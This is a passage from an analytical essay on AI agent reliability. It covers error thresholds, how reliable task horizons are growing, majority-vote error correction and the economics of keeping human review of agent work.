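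Whether a task needs such accuracy depends on its removal threshold. If a check costs $2 and catches 80% of errors, a threshold of 0.1% corresponds to a loss of $2,500 per error, and a threshold of 0.001% to a loss of $250,000. Such thresholds are reasonable for an agent that moves large sums or runs an industrial plant. The bill-paying firm had the same checking costs but lost only $500 per error, so it could stop checking at an error rate of 0.5%.

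One reply is that reliable horizons are growing quickly too. With a constant failure rate and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about six months after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon reaches it about 22 months after. On the curve for Opus 4.5, these delays are about 12 and 41 months. Rabanser and his co-authors expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as the one from 90% to 99%. Progress could still be quick, because with a constant failure rate each of these steps would take about a year at the current pace.

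This reply is strong for software tasks that a computer can score but weaker for ordinary work, where OpenAI's figures suggest that 80% horizons may be growing slowly. No one has measured a trend at 99% for either kind of work. The delays also depend on the curve keeping its shape as models improve, and OpenAI's curve appears to have flattened.

Others reply that error correction can build a reliable system from unreliable parts. If an agent is wrong on 10% of runs, the majority answer from five independent runs is wrong less than 1% of the time. The effect is even greater over many small steps. An agent with an error rate of 0.1% per step would almost certainly fail somewhere in a million steps. With five independent votes on each step, the majority would be wrong about once in 100 million steps, so the whole task would succeed about 99% of the time.

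Voting works only if the errors vary from run to run. It can correct the random failures that lower an agent's consistency score, but not the failures on the one-third of tasks that GPT-5 got wrong every time. It also requires small steps with answers that a program can compare. Such steps are easier to set up for reading invoices than for designing an experiment. The company also has to pay for every extra run.

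Firms may also delegate work before agents are reliable, because they fear falling behind competitors. At OpenAI, agents still failed on more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October. The median researcher nevertheless used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. The median researcher also said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months.

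Such heavy use makes sense even without competitive pressure, as long as people check the work. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour and reliably shows whether it succeeded. At a success rate of 46%, the agent saves 1.4 hours of work on average and its attempt takes half an hour to check, and it is worth trying at any rate above 17%. Without the check, 54% of the results would be wrong. An agent can therefore become useful long before people should stop checking its work, and low reliability mainly delays the removal of review.

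Doubts about reliability do not always delay the removal of human review. Some companies cut customer service staff before they knew whether their AI could do the work. A software company let the share of code changes without human review rise to about a third while it pressed its programmers to double their output.
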